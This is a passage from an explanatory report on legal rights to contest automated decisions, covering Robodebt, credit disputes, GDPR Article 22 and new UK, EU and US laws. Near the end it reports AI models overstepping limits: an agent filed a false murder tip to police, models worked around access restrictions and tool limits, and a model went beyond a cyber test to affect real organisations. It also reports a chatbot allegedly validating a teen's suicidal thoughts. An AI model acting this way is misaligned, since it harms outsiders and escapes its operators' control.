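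People could ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. From March 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that an average alone did not prove a debt. The person who had appealed no longer owed the money, but the department kept sending letters based on the same calculation to everyone else. It did not appeal against these rulings. The tribunal did not usually publish first-level decisions, whereas an appeal would probably have led to a public ruling that other recipients could cite. In its July 2023 report, the royal commission that investigated the scheme criticised the department for neither challenging the rulings nor changing its practice.

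The government's position became harder to maintain once recipients went to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Madeleine Masterton brought the first case in early 2019, but the government recalculated her debt as zero before the judges could rule on the method. SCHUFA similarly argued that OQ's case was pointless once it had erased her score. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, continued her claim after the government dropped her debt too. On 27 November 2019 the court declared her debt invalid, with the government's agreement. About a week earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

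In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million. It settled a class action that November, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The judge, Bernard Murphy, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. In 2025, after the royal commission uncovered more evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

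The judgment in Amato's case came more than two and a half years after the first known tribunal ruling against averaging. The class action compensated far more people than the tribunal had, but the government had stopped averaging before that case was settled. Amato's case probably did more to end the practice, because a judgment on the method would have applied to everyone whose debt was based on an average.

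### What made people object

In all three cases, people learned of a problem directly. A user sees that a post is gone and receives reasons, an American borrower receives a notice that names the credit agency, and a Robodebt recipient received a demand for money. But people can learn of a bad result without learning that it was a mistake. The Australian government collected about A$751 million from people, many of whom did not know that the calculation was unlawful.

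The number of objections also depends on how clearly a company tells people where they can object. Pinterest users submitted only eight eligible disputes to Appeals Centre Europe in about seven months. Pinterest has fewer users than the centre's other platforms, but the centre had also suggested that Pinterest explain this option more clearly.

Charging no fee probably matters a great deal, but objecting was free in all of these cases, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect. High stakes matter too. The centre started accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its most common type. Losing an account can mean losing friends, photographs or an income, so users may be willing to wait 65 days, the centre's average time for a decision. Few would wait that long over a deleted joke, but more might press an appeal button in the app.

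Standard forms save people effort but can make complaints easier to dismiss. Equifax's short list of descriptions left customers little room to explain an unusual error. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) says that credit agencies' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences. People who copy a template or use the same chatbot could easily send similar letters about different, genuine mistakes. A form that asked for the facts of each case would take longer to fill in, but the resulting complaints would be harder to reject in bulk.

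### How one person's win reached others

A ruling helps other people most when it applies to a method and they can find out about it. Amato's case met both conditions, unlike the earlier tribunal decisions. Publishing data can help even without a ruling. ProPublica could compare the credit agencies because the CFPB makes complaint data public, and Democratic senators then wrote to Experian and TransUnion about the findings.

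Organisations can combine cases that would prove little separately. One Slovak post that a filter missed could be an accident, but hundreds suggest that the filter handles Slovak badly. Appeals Centre Europe passed examples from the three civil society groups to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks, a category of widespread harm that the largest platforms must assess and reduce. The DSA lists following dispute bodies' decisions as one way to reduce these risks. The groups' cases could therefore lead to changes through the regulators even if platforms ignore the individual decisions, though it is too early to know whether this will happen. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law article, goes further and calls for a right for affected groups to contest AI systems together. Unions have already done something similar by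 supporting several drivers' claims at once.

A regulator can change a system for everyone without waiting for a suitable claimant, as the CFPB did with Equifax. However, people who rely on a regulator also depend on its priorities. The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, alleging that Experian routinely passed disputes on to companies and accepted their answers, even when it had evidence that those companies were unreliable. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026.

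The CFPB now directs people to dispute an error with the credit agency before they complain to the regulator. It says this follows the procedure in the Fair Credit Reporting Act and will keep out fraudulent complaints. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, called the change an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and said that people have the right to choose where to complain first. Requiring a dispute first seems reasonable if agencies investigate properly, but the CFPB itself found that Equifax did not. In 2025, 88% of people who complained about credit reporting said they had already tried to resolve the issue with the company, so the new step may remove few genuine complaints. It may instead discourage tired people from continuing, and fewer complaints would give the regulator less evidence of patterns.

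### The case for letting people object

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people need both individual rights and oversight through regulators and audits, although these cases might suggest that lawmakers should concentrate on oversight. They observe that American proposals for regulating AI focused mainly on checking systems in advance, and they want a right for individuals to contest decisions too. They model this right on due process, the principle that the government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes something important from them.

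Hearings can catch errors that no audit of the system would find. An audit may show that a lender's software is accurate for 99% of applicants, but it will not reveal that the software confused one applicant with her sister, a mistake the applicant would spot at once. Appeals can also correct individual errors in content moderation. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, which the photographer had blurred as Meta's rules required. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the picture and agreed with the photographer, and Meta restored it three months later. The photographer had good reason to appeal, whether or not the appeal improved Facebook's filters.

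Another reason for due process is respect for the person affected. A person who can respond takes part in the decision, and even if they lose, someone has had to listen and give reasons. The European Commission had a similar aim when it first proposed the European right in 1990.

This second argument depends on how the organisation handles the objection. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) describes near-identical replies that credit agencies had each used more than 1,000 times. Someone who receives one may have had an error corrected but is unlikely to feel heard. An appeal that nobody really considers may do harm, because the organisation can cite it as proof of fairness. Green made the same criticism of human reviewers who merely approve a computer's results.

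Kaminski and Urban compare existing appeal procedures by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also gives people substantive rights, which limit what the organisation may decide. Robodebt shows why substantive rights matter. Recipients won at the tribunal because Australian law required proof of a debt, and averaged income did not prove one. If the law had guaranteed only a procedure, the department could have heard each appeal, repeated the calculation and sent the same bill.

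## Who has to act under newer laws on automated decisions and AI?

Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan, and the applicant never complains or asks for reasons. A standing duty, such as a duty to test the software, still protects her, unlike a right to human review, which she would have to invoke. The newer laws in Europe and the United States contain both kinds of protection, but in very different proportions.

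### The UK drops the general prohibition

The MPs who wanted to remove Article 22 from UK law in 2021 failed, but Parliament later weakened it. The Conservative government withdrew its first reform bill and lost a second when it called the 2024 election. Labour then revived the main idea in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since 5 February 2026. According to Mondaq, the government avoided larger changes because it wanted to keep the EU's adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK.

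Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a company using most kinds of data no longer has to meet one of the old article's three exceptions, so a lender may now be able to rely on its legitimate interests alone. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, still need explicit consent or a strong public interest. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change is not retroactive, so someone refused a loan in January 2026 can still rely on the old article.

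A company that automates an important decision must have safeguards that give people information about the decision and enable them to respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An applicant who stays silent should therefore at least learn that software refused her. This could help more than a privacy notice she skipped when she applied, although the Act does not say when the company must provide the information. Nobody has to look at her application again unless she asks.

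British customers can still request a human review, but they have therefore largely lost the other use of Article 22, which was to argue that the company was not allowed to automate the decision.

The Act requires a human review in one situation even if nobody asks for one. The police may withhold information about an automated decision from the person concerned, for example to protect an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The Act doesn't require such a review for a jobseeker who never discovers that software rejected her.

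Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases. They could decide that a brief check is enough, or that a manager who only glances at candidates marked red is not meaningfully involved, which would bring many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment study within the rules.

Complaining may become a little easier. Since 19 June 2026, organisations must provide a way to make data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

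### The EU considers a looser test

The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The article would set out when organisations may make certain automated decisions, rather than give people a right against them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the one for contracts "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

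AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clearer wording in their joint opinion. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle that the CJEU had found in OQ's case.

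The switch from a right to a permission probably matters less than these objections suggest. A text that allows automated decisions *only* in certain situations still works as a prohibition, as the EU's 2008 rules for police cooperation did. Clearer wording would help, because companies could otherwise try to reopen an argument that the CJEU has settled.

The looser test for contracts could have a greater effect. A lender that receives 20 applications a day could easily have employees assess them all, so under the regulators' strict reading, it would struggle to show that automation is necessary. The Commission's wording would remove that objection. The lender would still have to offer human intervention, but only applicants who asked would get it. More automated decisions would become lawful, and protection against mistakes in them would depend more on individuals invoking their rights.

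The member states have changed their minds about this at least once. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. But the draft of 21 May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again included an amendment to the article. The draft restored the words "right not to be subject", but its preamble stated that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The Council thus kept the traditional wording and much of the Commission's practical change.

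The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had wanted an assessment of the likely effects first. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) summarises the position's main points on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so it is uncertain how much of the May wording survived.

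Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy group noyb classified in its *Ranking* (2026). GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* shows that the centre-right European People's Party tabled 248 amendments that would reduce privacy and 24 that would increase it. The Greens tabled 8 that would reduce it and 25 that would increase it. These counts are only a rough guide to how Parliament will vote on Article 22, because noyb campaigns against much of the package and the counts cover all the privacy changes. For now, the existing article applies.

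### What the changes could mean for workers

Two researchers at the European Trade Union Institute tested the Commission's proposal by applying it to four past workplace disputes, including the Uber drivers' case. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that they concluded Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though employees could have made the same decisions.

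The institute's researchers work for the union side, and nobody can know how the Amsterdam judges would have applied a different law. Uber would still have owed the drivers a human review. But a dismissed driver who had to request that review would have been worse off than one who could show the dismissal was unlawful from the start.

The study's concern about access to data may be more serious. The Commission proposes to let companies refuse some access requests made for purposes other than data protection, and Turki gives the example of a worker collecting evidence for an employment dispute. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court rejected Uber's argument that it could refuse drivers' requests on this ground. Without the data, the drivers could hardly have shown how little Uber's reviewers had done.

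The Council's May draft is narrower. A company would have to demonstrate that the person had an "abusive intention", for example because they had offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. The preamble also mentions people who intend to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer might try to use this wording against a worker preparing a lawsuit. Organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22 would still have to inform people in advance, without being asked, because a new exemption from that duty would not cover them.

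### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. High-risk systems include many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

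The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer considers a high-risk system's score and then refuses the loan, the applicant can ask what part the score played. CK's victory at the CJEU did not clearly extend to decisions like this. But Article 86 does not provide a human review, and it applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. The affected person also has to request the explanation.

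The rest of the Act relies much more on standing duties. Companies that develop high-risk systems must assess the risks, examine their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. They must also inform people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

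These duties would protect the applicant who stayed silent, even if she never learned the name of the lender's software. National market surveillance authorities, which check products for safety, can investigate without a complaint from her.

These duties have not started, however. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and most of the high-risk rules. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a later compromise that changes the timetable, and Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May. Under this agreement, the duties for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment tools begin on 2 December 2027.

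Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Commission had not proposed to postpone, so on its face people have been able to use it since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a lender could argue that nobody can invoke the right yet. If the lender is wrong, the right took effect 16 months before the duties that would make a good explanation possible. An employer, for example, may struggle to explain a recruitment tool whose developer does not yet have to document how it works.

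### A message with every refused loan

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants rights at the point when they are most likely to object. Since 20 November 2026, a lender whose credit assessment involves automated processing has had to offer human intervention on request. The applicant can get an explanation, give their side, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" is broader than "solely", so a lender cannot avoid this duty by having an employee approve the computer's result.

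If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant that the assessment was automated, that they can ask for a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. In the invented example of 100,000 refusals, a message like this and an easy way to respond greatly increased the number of claims. The directive requires the message but not an easy way to respond, and lenders could still put the information at the end of a long email.

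Some of the directive's protections apply even if the borrower requests nothing. Lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate financial information, and they may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. National authorities enforce these rules. The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, where a refusal could matter even more.

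Applicants still have to ask for a human review, whereas the one the Commission had in mind for banks in 1992 did not depend on a request. The new directive makes asking much easier, which helps applicants who suspect a mistake but does much less for those who do not.

### Humans must close the accounts

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 does the most to remove the need for individuals to act. It covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and delivery riders, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a country has missed the deadline, a rider there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

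Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and it applies even if the worker does not object. The platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Drivers like those Uber dismissed for suspected fraud would therefore have the reasons before deciding whether to challenge the dismissal.

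For other decisions, such as pay or the allocation of jobs, workers can demand an explanation and a review, even if software only supported the decision. The platform has two weeks to reply to a request for review. If the platform finds that the decision violated the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. A platform would therefore break this rule if it repeatedly corrected the same error without looking for its cause, as Equifax was able to do.

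Platforms must give workers' representatives detailed information about their automated systems and, at least every two years, involve them in evaluating how the systems affect workers. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country generally has to pay for an expert to help the representatives. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it. A union can therefore examine how the app treats thousands of riders, which a rider who sees only their own jobs cannot do.

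Representatives can also ask for reviews and, if a worker approves, bring proceedings on the worker's behalf. Data protection authorities enforce the main rules on algorithms and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR.

The directive still depends on people applying it honestly. A platform could hire someone to approve hundreds of account closures a day, which is how human involvement failed elsewhere. To prevent this, the directive requires enough trained staff with the authority to overrule the software, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Inspectors will have to check whether these staff actually overrule it.

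Warehouse and office workers have no equivalent protection. In Agence Europe's *Platform Work Directive paves way for new global EU instrument*, the European Trade Union Institute hopes the directive will lead to broader rules on algorithms at work. A report from FES, a German political foundation, recommends the quicker route of making every country implement Article 80 of the GDPR in full, so representatives could more easily act for workers.

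### California lets people opt out

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use it must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover important decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Before using the technology, a business must tell people what it is for and how they can opt out. People can also ask how the technology produced a decision about them.

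Unlike human review, an opt-out lets a person act before the software makes a mistake. But a business does not have to offer one if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Many employers can also refuse opt-outs for certain hiring and work-allocation tools, if the tools work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. A jobseeker may therefore have no choice, although the employer must check its tool.

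The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Earlier drafts also covered some tools that merely assisted people. The regulator defined human involvement fairly strictly. The person must understand the output, consider it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who ignores the candidates marked red would not meet this definition, but someone has to find out that the manager is doing this.

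Businesses must also assess the risks of using the technology for important decisions. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. The privacy regulator and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, and consumers cannot sue over violations.

### Colorado gives up its main standing duty

Colorado moved in the opposite direction from the EU's AI Act by repealing and replacing its 2024 AI law. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. It was originally due to start on 1 February 2026, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), and the legislature later moved this to 30 June. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in court, and LawFuel reports that a judge suspended its enforcement at both sides' request.

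The legislature then replaced the law before it took effect, voting 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the annual assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Skadden sees the change as a sign that opposition from industry and the Trump administration may be influencing some states.

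Companies still have standing duties, mostly concerning information. They must document their technology, keep records and tell people about its use before an important decision. Bright Defense, a security company, says in *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) that companies must also explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. The law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), so adding a human at the end of the process does not automatically exempt a company.

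A person who receives an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, obtain human review. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that many of the industries likely to use this technology are exempt. Individuals cannot sue, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, and the attorney general must finish writing detailed rules before then.

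Under the 2024 law, a lender would have had to look for discrimination even if no applicant suspected it. Under its replacement, a refused applicant learns more about her own case but must do more of the checking herself. She may find a wrong income figure in her file, but she cannot see whether the software treats women worse than men.

### Have lawmakers moved away from individual rights?

Lawmakers have mostly combined individual rights with duties that protect people even if they never object. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive add substantial duties of this kind, while the UK and Colorado have removed important ones and kept rights that people must invoke themselves. The Digital Omnibus could do something similar on a smaller scale. California requires risk assessments but leaves it to individuals to opt out or appeal.

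Lawmakers have been more willing to require organisations to tell people about automation than to require a human decision that nobody has requested. Every law in the table requires organisations to provide some information without being asked, and the credit directive requires it when a loan is refused. This should help with one of the main reasons people rarely object. Apart from the British police rule, only the Platform Work Directive requires a human decision without a request, and only for decisions such as closing an account.

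Article 86, both European directives and Colorado's law can all apply even when a person was involved in the decision, which avoids the old argument about whether it was "solely" automated. The laws in the UK and California still depend on whether a human really took part, so organisations there have more reason to add a reviewer who does little.

| Law | What a person can demand | What binds the organisation anyway | Main enforcers | Status in December 2026 |
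|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Human review, a chance to respond and contest | Information about the decision, limits on sensitive data | ICO, courts | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Human review, as under Article 22 today | Automation only under an exception, but with a looser contract test | Data protection authorities, courts | Proposal, Parliament's position expected in February 2027 |
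| EU AI Act | Explanation of the AI system's role and the decision (Article 86) | Risk checks, human oversight, notice | Market surveillance authorities | Article 86 arguably since 2 August 2026, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 under the May agreement |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation, a chance to respond, human review | Notice with each refusal, limits on data | National authorities | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
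| EU Platform Work Directive | Explanation, review within two weeks | Human decision on closing accounts, regular evaluation with workers' representatives | Data protection authorities, national authorities, courts | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
| California's rules | Opt-out or human appeal, explanation | Notice before use, risk assessment | Privacy regulator, attorney general | Compliance due from 1 January 2027 |
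| Colorado's law | Correction of data, human review in some cases | Notice, explanation of adverse outcomes, records | Attorney general | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it |

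## Which harms from advanced AI could individual rights reach?

Nearly all the rights discussed so far apply to a decision about one person, such as a refused loan or a closed account. The most capable AI models, and the agents built on them, can make such decisions, but they can also harm people in quite different ways, such as by feeding a user's delusions or breaking into a stranger's computer. In those cases, it is much less clear who could object and what they could object to.

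### What a claim needs

People who got results from their rights against automated decisions usually had most of the following:

- An identifiable person. SCHUFA had scored OQ in particular. By contrast, Djeffal mentions traffic systems that automatically set speed limits and ban overtaking. These affect every driver on the road, but none of them is the subject of the decision.
- A discrete decision. CK could point to a phone contract that a company had refused. A gradual change, such as slightly worse shifts each week, is harder to contest.
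- Notice. Refused borrowers at least know about the refusal, while Foodinho's privacy notice never told riders that the company profiled them.
- A responsible organisation. SCHUFA said that its clients made the decisions, and OQ needed the CJEU to establish that the score could be one too.
- Harm that someone can still reverse. A lender can approve a loan after a review, but an employer will rarely reopen a job it has filled.
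- A claim worth the effort. Few people would do what CK did over €10 a month.

Some of these conditions have substitutes. The organisations that defeated SyRI did not need a claimant whom the system had wrongly accused, and money can partly make up for irreversible harm. The table is therefore a rough judgement of where individuals would struggle.

| Harm | Identifiable person | Discrete decision | Notice | Responsible organisation | Reversible | Worth the effort |
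|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan or job | Yes | Yes | Of the refusal, less often of the software | Yes, sometimes two | Loans often, jobs rarely | Seldom |
| AI agent acting for a company | Usually | Sometimes, or many small steps | Only if the result is visible | The company, perhaps the developer | Often | Depends on the loss |
| Manipulation or dependence in chatbot use | Yes | No | Often late | The developer | Sometimes | If the injury is severe |
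| Errors spread over millions | Hard to single out | Many small ones | Hardly ever | Usually | In principle | No |
| Severe misuse or loss of control | Perhaps only afterwards | Usually none about a person | Possibly too late | Disputed or unknown | Often not | Too late to prevent it |

Refused loans meet more of the conditions than any other harm in the table, but they have produced few known claims. It would therefore be unsurprising if people rarely used individual rights against the harms further down.

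### Agents that act for a company

Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent handle claims, and the agent refuses to pay for a customer's damaged car. Legally, this is similar to refusing a loan. The insurer is the controller, so it is responsible for the agent's decision. If no employee really assessed the refusal, the customer can probably demand a human review under Article 22.

That review may do little for the next customer. Bygrave points out that the GDPR is aimed mainly at controllers and the firms that process data for them, which may have had no part in designing the system. An insurer that rents a model can reverse one refusal and rewrite its instructions to the agent, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The developer could fix the cause but may never hear of the mistake.

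Agents also make the decision harder to find. The insurer's agent might ask a garage's agent for an estimate, have another program check the estimate for fraud, and then leave the claim at the back of a queue without refusing it. The customer would see only a delay. Bygrave says systems made up of several decision-making units are among the hardest to explain. Since OQ's case, a step that largely determines the result can count as the decision, but the customer would first have to find out which step it was.

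### A false tip about a murder

An agent can also affect people who have no dealings with the company running it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form as if it might have information about a killing. The tip is marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

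It is hard to name anyone who could have invoked a right over this. The police department received the tip, but Article 22 would not have helped it even in Europe, because the article protects individuals. The victim's family had the most reason to be upset, but the model had made no decision about them, and the GDPR does not cover data about the dead. If a tip like this accused a living person in Europe, that person might be able to have the false data erased, but only after learning about the tip.

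The police themselves did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. The company's models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

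Anthropic did not name the organisations, because they had asked it not to and because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but they leave people who use those websites unable to tell whether any of this concerned them. That hardly matters when the damage is so small, but it would if a model had changed somebody's benefit record and the agency had kept quiet.

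According to Fortune, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. If this works, it will protect far more people than correcting any one website's records would. None of the people or agencies affected had a right under data protection law to demand this change.

### Suing over chatbots

Chatbots can harm users over months of conversation without making a decision about them, so Article 22 is of little use. In the United States, families have sued for damages instead. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months, according to the lawsuit his parents filed that August against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and offered to draft a suicide note. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025)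 reports that they want unspecified monetary damages.

The parents rely on the law of defective products more than on any right concerning data. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company. The law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this as applying familiar doctrines to a new situation. One of these doctrines treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The family does not have to show that software made a decision or that no human took part.

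These claimants have two other advantages over a refused borrower. A conversation leaves a transcript, so they can quote what the chatbot wrote, whereas OQ could not see how SCHUFA had weighed her data. Damages for a death or serious injury can also be large enough to attract a lawyer.

Many people have now sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints on 13 and 14 October alone, eight from state attorneys general and five from private claimants. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, filed four of the private suits with other lawyers and had already filed a dozen others. Many of the earlier cases are part of one coordinated proceeding in California, so families can share some of the work that OQ and CK had to do alone.

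The claimants also include people acting for someone who may never have used the product. The court's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a case brought by First County Bank as executor for a woman whose son, a ChatGPT user, killed her. Article 22 could not have helped her, because nobody had made an automated decision about her.

So far these are mostly allegations. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit over a chatbot's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't settle who is right. Claimants may find it hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, especially if the person was already ill.

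If a court finds the design defective, its ruling could help other users much more than reversing one loan refusal helps other borrowers, because all the users have the same design. A private settlement would not have this effect. Companies can also change a product while a case is pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. The lawsuit probably contributed, although the company was also under public pressure over teenagers' safety.

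Damages are less useful for milder harm. Someone who spends five hours a day with a chatbot and loses touch with friends may have a real grievance, but no medical bill or clear date of injury. They may not even see it as harm while it is happening. The people who sue are therefore likely to be those with the worst outcomes, and we can learn little from their cases about how common dependence is.

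The attorneys general do not have to wait for an injured person to hire a lawyer. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and Iowa has added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. An ordinary user would be poorly placed to bring that second claim. Still, the states' complaints draw on individual experience. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite incidents of physical harm, warnings from whistleblowers, and OpenAI's own admissions.

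### Losses that nobody can see

Suppose employers use one AI model to screen a million applications from people over 50. A fair process would have invited 100,000 applicants to interviews, but the model is slightly biased and invites only 90,000, so 10,000 people missed an interview because of the bias. Each of the 910,000 rejected applicants has only about a 1% chance of being one of them. Someone who examined a single file would probably find a plausible reason for the rejection.

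Other losses are certain but tiny for each person. If a shopping agent steers five million users towards products that cost €2 more, together they lose €10 million, but hardly anyone will complain about €2. A consumer organisation could sue for them where the law allows, but somebody must first compare what the agent recommended with what it could have recommended.

Regulators can examine such a system as a whole. When the pandemic kept students from sitting their exams in 2020, the International Baccalaureate Organization, which runs school exams in many countries, used an algorithm to set their final grades. Bygrave reports that Norway's data protection authority drafted a decision against the grading, relying partly on the general duty to process data fairly, which applies whether or not a student objects. A student with a disappointing grade could not work out alone whether the method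 treated students like her unfairly.

The GDPR is also limited to personal data, so it generally does not protect a group as such if nobody can link the data to particular people. A model that gives worse legal advice in Portuguese than in English could harm many people without using any data about them.

### Severe misuse and loss of control

Severe misuse means using a model to do great damage, such as shutting down a hospital's computers. Loss of control means a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. In both cases the victims may have had no contact with the model or its developer, so they have nothing to request or appeal against before the harm occurs.

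A much milder incident shows how outsiders can become involved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Presumably those people had not agreed to take part. The institute discovered this and published a report on 4 August 2026.

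Victims can sue for damages, and the prospect of paying gives a developer a reason to be careful. But this incentive is weakest for the worst accidents. A company worth €100 billion that causes €1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has less reason to prevent the accident than the damage would justify. Victims may also have nobody to sue if an anonymous attacker used a model that anyone can download.

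The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around part of this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award extra damages that reflect the larger risk. Defendants in individual cases would then pay for dangers that no victim could ever sue over. This would work only if small accidents happen first and judges can estimate what might have happened. It would also be hard to apply to the Philadelphia tip, where it is doubtful that anyone suffered a loss.

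Employees are probably the individuals best placed to act early. An engineer who sees a company skip a safety test knows of the problem before anyone outside is hurt. EU whistleblower protections cover reports of breaches of the AI Act. But even with legal protection, employees who speak up risk their careers, and they can report only what the company has noticed or what they see themselves.

### Sceptics and defenders of individual rights

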